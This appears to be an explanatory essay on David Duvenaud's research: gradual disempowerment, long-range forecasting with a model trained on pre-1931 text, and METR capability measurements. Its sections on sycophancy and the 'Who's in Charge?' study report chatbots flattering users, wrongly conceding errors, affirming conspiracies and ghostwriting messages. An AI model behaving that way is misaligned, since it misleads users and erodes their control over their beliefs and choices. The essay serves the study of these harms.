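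Wiblin pointed out that that reply works only if there are no moral facts to discover. If there are, later generations may be closer to the truth, and locking in today's values could be a serious mistake. Duvenaud answered that AI successors would not necessarily care about the truth either, so people should not give up control in the hope that they will.

He thinks that in a good future people would probably hand most of the work of running things to AI, as long as they would approve of the results if the AI asked them. He also described himself as "pretty morally confused", and said that with more thought he might become "much more OK" with a universe full of self-copying space probes that were enjoying themselves.

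## What he thinks machine learning academics should work on

Duvenaud wants far more research on both acute loss of control and civilisational alignment. He told 80,000 Hours that work on acute loss of control is "massively underinvested in" in absolute terms, and that civilisational alignment is even more neglected in relative terms, with the major caveat that progress on it is much harder to make. He is therefore not asking everyone who studies deceptive models to switch to civilisational alignment. In a forum comment, he added that the two subjects may call for somewhat different skills, in which case the choice depends a good deal on what a researcher can do well.

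He also conceded that civilisational alignment is less neglected than it sounds. Much of it consists of better forecasting, better government and better ways of reaching agreements, which nobody opposes. He thinks people neglect how to design institutions that use language models, and how to design them for a world in which machines can replace people entirely.

A lot of this work is not machine learning, and Duvenaud calls himself an amateur at that part of it. He said he had gone on the podcast partly to give an analysis naive enough to bait sociologists, historians and economists into doing better. He complains that most economists build models in which machines end up complementing human workers, and treat anything beyond that as unimaginable.

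He did mention some work that suits computer scientists. One example is filling a simulated village or small economy with language models to see which arrangements last, though he thinks these simulations are still ridiculously simple. He also favours technology that would let rivals check that an AI system will keep an agreement, but warns that AI systems may find such tools easier to use than people do.

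Several of Duvenaud's collaborators are working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, a set of precise questions about people's loss of influence that forecasters could answer. He says he does little of this work himself, but he has suggested tracking sexually transmitted diseases, since a steep fall might mean that people had become too isolated to meet. Good measures are hard to find, because a fall might also mean that public health had improved. The share of national income going to humans could mislead too. He expects hybrids of humans and AI to campaign for legal recognition as human, and if they won, the share could stay high while ordinary people got very little.

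### His tests for a project

Duvenaud's main test is whether anyone else already has a reason to do the work. Financial firms have a strong incentive to predict prices, so an academic who does the same adds little. Forecasts of what would happen if governments adopted a particular policy would help everyone, but he expects too few people to produce them. Wiblin thought a good forecasting model would have commercial value anyway.

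Duvenaud's other test is a warning against "nerd sniping", a term technical people use for distracting someone with a puzzle too interesting to leave alone. He said his greatest fear was doing this to himself. An academic needs both tests, since companies also ignore many problems because they don't matter.

He thinks tenure exists to protect this kind of unusual work, and that his university explicitly encourages professors to use it that way. He has many complaints about universities, but said that in this respect they were "covering themselves in glory". Doctoral students who follow his advice take a much bigger risk, because they don't have tenure and still need papers that a hiring committee will recognise.

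### How his view of the safety field changed

In February 2022 Duvenaud was much more worried about AI safety growing too much than too little. He told Gates that the field had more money than "even we know how to spend right now", and that he was really afraid of it growing much faster. His example was statistics, which he teaches. He said it had gone bad, then ossified and wasted everyone's time for about 50 years. He argued that once a field fills with people who care about stupid questions, nobody can find and fire them all. He was also uneasy about AI safety becoming mainstream, because a big new institute might spend its time on self-driving cars.

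Duvenaud called the practical work on aligning language models "doomed", but also about the best thing he could imagine people doing. His doubt was about what an AI system should do when the person it serves objects to its help, a problem he saw no way around. If the system always takes the person's word, it can never do much beyond the obvious, but if it overrules the person, as a parent would, it could be wrong. He nevertheless went on to lead practical work himself, on evaluations at Anthropic.

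By August 2025 he was calling the same field massively underinvested. He has not explained the change, but the two statements can be reconciled, since a field can have more money than its few researchers can use and still do far too little research. His fear of the field's growth is harder to reconcile with his invitation to whole disciplines to join it. Perhaps he worries less about historians and economists because they would bring expertise he lacks, but a popular subject attracts hangers-on from those disciplines too.

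Duvenaud regrets abandoning his papers on toy problems, and his experience still suggests that academics should publish such work. Other people published nearly identical papers, which he came to see as valuable to the field, and such papers take few resources to produce.

### Flattery and dependence on chatbots

Duvenaud is a co-author of an early study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. His part in it was small: the list of contributions credits him with feedback on the draft. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all now long out of date. They gave the assistants four kinds of task:

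- commenting on a text that the user claimed to like or dislike
- answering a question and then hearing "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- answering after the user had suggested an answer
- discussing a famous poem that the user had credited to the wrong poet

All five showed the problem. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions when the user challenged it. A wrong suggestion from the user cut the accuracy of Meta's model by up to 27%.

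The researchers then looked for a cause in the training. Companies collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a preference model, which scores the assistant's answers during its training. In 15,000 such pairs, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people had chosen. The preference model for Claude 2 scored a flattering answer above a bare correction 95% of the time, though this was a severe test because the flattering answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering answer higher 45% of the time.

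Duvenaud's later work with Mrinank Sharma, who led that study, is closer to his present concerns. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that chatbots were weakening people's control over their own lives. They count a person as disempowered in a situation if the person's beliefs are false, or if their value judgements or actions do not reflect their own values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, a chatbot might tell them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into caring less about it, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view.

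The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for this kind of harm. They took 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

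Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot could badly distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software. In some of the worst cases, the chatbot agreed with users that they were the target of a conspiracy, or wrote their romantic messages word for word. A few users later regretted sending these messages, including one who wrote "it wasn't me".

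In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often with regret. They were still above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because those users had not noticed. Training models on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. The researchers checked one of Anthropic's preference models and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged the behaviour much.

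The potential for harm also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but nobody knows why. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

This is modest evidence for gradual disempowerment. The researchers suggest that if people who rely on AI in this way outcompete people who don't, more of the economy's decisions may stop reflecting anyone's values. They measured only single conversations, so this is still conjecture. The study does well on Duvenaud's first test in one respect, because a company has little commercial reason to look for harms that its customers enjoy. But Anthropic employed two of the four researchers and supplied the data, so companies do sometimes pay for such work.

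### A language model from 1930

In a recent project, Duvenaud is trying to make long-range forecasting testable. He wants to ask a language model open questions about the future, such as what a newspaper headline will be in 2035, but nobody can check the answers for years. So he proposes to train a model only on text from before 1931, develop methods that help it predict the 1940s, and then apply the same methods to a model trained on text up to 2025.

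Predicting open-ended text has an advantage over answering yes-or-no questions, because the questions give away information about the future. Duvenaud said that if a visitor from the future asked whether he was worried about Lithuania invading Canada, the question itself would make him start to worry. A model that has to assign probabilities to every possible headline gets no such hint. But its score then depends heavily on wording, and a new nickname for a president could affect the score more than the event the headline reports.

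Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented the first large model from this work in *Introducing talkie* (2026). Alec Radford was one of the creators of OpenAI's GPT models. Talkie has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and was trained on 260 billion tokens (fragments of words) from English texts published before 1931, including books, newspapers and patents.

As an early test of the model's foresight, they took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and measured how unlikely each one was under the model. They scored each description in bits per byte, or −log₂(p)/n, where p is the probability the model gives the text and n is its length in bytes. For a 100-byte description, a score of 1.0 means a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and a score of 1.2 means 2⁻¹²⁰, about a million times less likely. Scores rose for events after 1930, especially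 those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

It is too early to call this forecasting. Part of the rise must come from new names and words. Some later text also got past the team's filters and gave the model details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This text probably came from modern introductions to old books or from misdated documents. Such leaks make the 1930s and 1940s look more predictable than they were, and those decades are where one would first look for real foresight.

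*Chronologic* (2026), an outside benchmark of how well models represent the past, found that the version of talkie trained to follow instructions struggled even to fill in missing text. It wrote period passages better than other models with freely downloadable parameters, but was only modestly good at matching the style of a given decade.

The larger difficulty is that researchers can check a method's predictions about what followed the policies governments chose, but not about what would have followed the ones they rejected, which are the forecasts Duvenaud most wants. He also accepts that events are speeding up, which could make methods that worked on the past less reliable. He hopes that testing on the past will at least show which kinds of prediction deserve confidence.

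Talkie also shows how easily a project can drift towards the fun technical problems Duvenaud worries about. Its forecasting work so far consists of one early experiment, and Levine and colleagues spend much more of their report on other matters, such as whether a model from 1930 can learn to program and how to teach it conversation from etiquette manuals. Some of this is necessary groundwork. They found that, for the same amount of computation, training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions, and that simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

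### His colleagues' objection

Many of Duvenaud's colleagues do not accept the premise of this research. He says those who still work on machine learning at universities tell him that they have worked with AI for a long time, and that building agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) is harder than he thinks. Their objection deserves some weight, because researchers had promised capable agents for decades, and people who have built systems that failed know a lot about why they fail.

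Duvenaud answers that the colleagues who took AGI seriously have left for the AI companies. Jimmy Ba, for example, co-founded xAI, and several of Duvenaud's former students work at Anthropic, xAI and Google. This may explain why he hears so much doubt at the university, but it doesn't show that the doubters are wrong. The people who left also have a financial interest in believing that AGI is close. The departures can't be the whole explanation, because Duvenaud said he hears the same doubts from philosophers and economists, most of whom couldn't have left for similar jobs.

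Measurements are a better way to settle the question, and they contradict his colleagues. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed the best models' horizons doubling every four months. An update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

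The horizons are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. The rapid growth, which is the strongest evidence against his colleagues' view, does not depend on the exact horizons.

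The gains are clearest on tasks with checkable answers, and models are still weaker at work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the result, but this is much harder for work such as choosing a research direction, where success is slow to appear or hard to define. His colleagues could be right about that kind of work. Duvenaud's forecast depends on machines eventually becoming good at it, because running a company or a government consists largely of such judgements.

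### Whether academics can afford this work

The weaknesses METR found are good news for academics in the short run, because much of the research Duvenaud recommends depends on this kind of judgement. Working out what it means for a group of people to lose influence requires almost no computing power. Duvenaud and his co-authors have also been working with the researcher Gideon Futerman on a detailed account of how people might build institutions that stop serving them even though they could still switch the machines off. This work requires almost no computing power either.

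His own experiments relied more on outside help. For the sycophancy study, OpenAI gave free access to its models and a charitable funder paid for computing. The code and questions are public, so an outsider could repeat the tests of the assistants, but the work on Claude 2's preference model required access to Anthropic's systems. *Who's in Charge?* depended on private conversations held by Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues published their instructions for rating conversations, so other companies can run the same analysis. A professor without a company partner, however, could only use conversations that people chose to donate.

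Talkie had funding and computing power from Anthropic and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation. Duvenaud had told 80,000 Hours that the team was starting with "pretty small models", and he hoped that someone who had just sold a company would take the project over. Other groups have managed with less. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with about half as many parameters as talkie and compares several smaller ones, including one with 340 million. On text from after its cutoff, the 1913 model scored 1.60 bits per byte, almost the same as talkie. The two models have different cutoffs, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that a smaller team can build a model good enough for experiments.

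The next steps will be harder to afford. Levine and colleagues planned to scale talkie up to the level of GPT-3, and later the original ChatGPT, to learn how forecasting improves with size. Without training a model that large, a university group could clean old texts, check them for later information that has leaked in, or design better tests. Duvenaud suggested that separate teams might share the work of cleaning the data.
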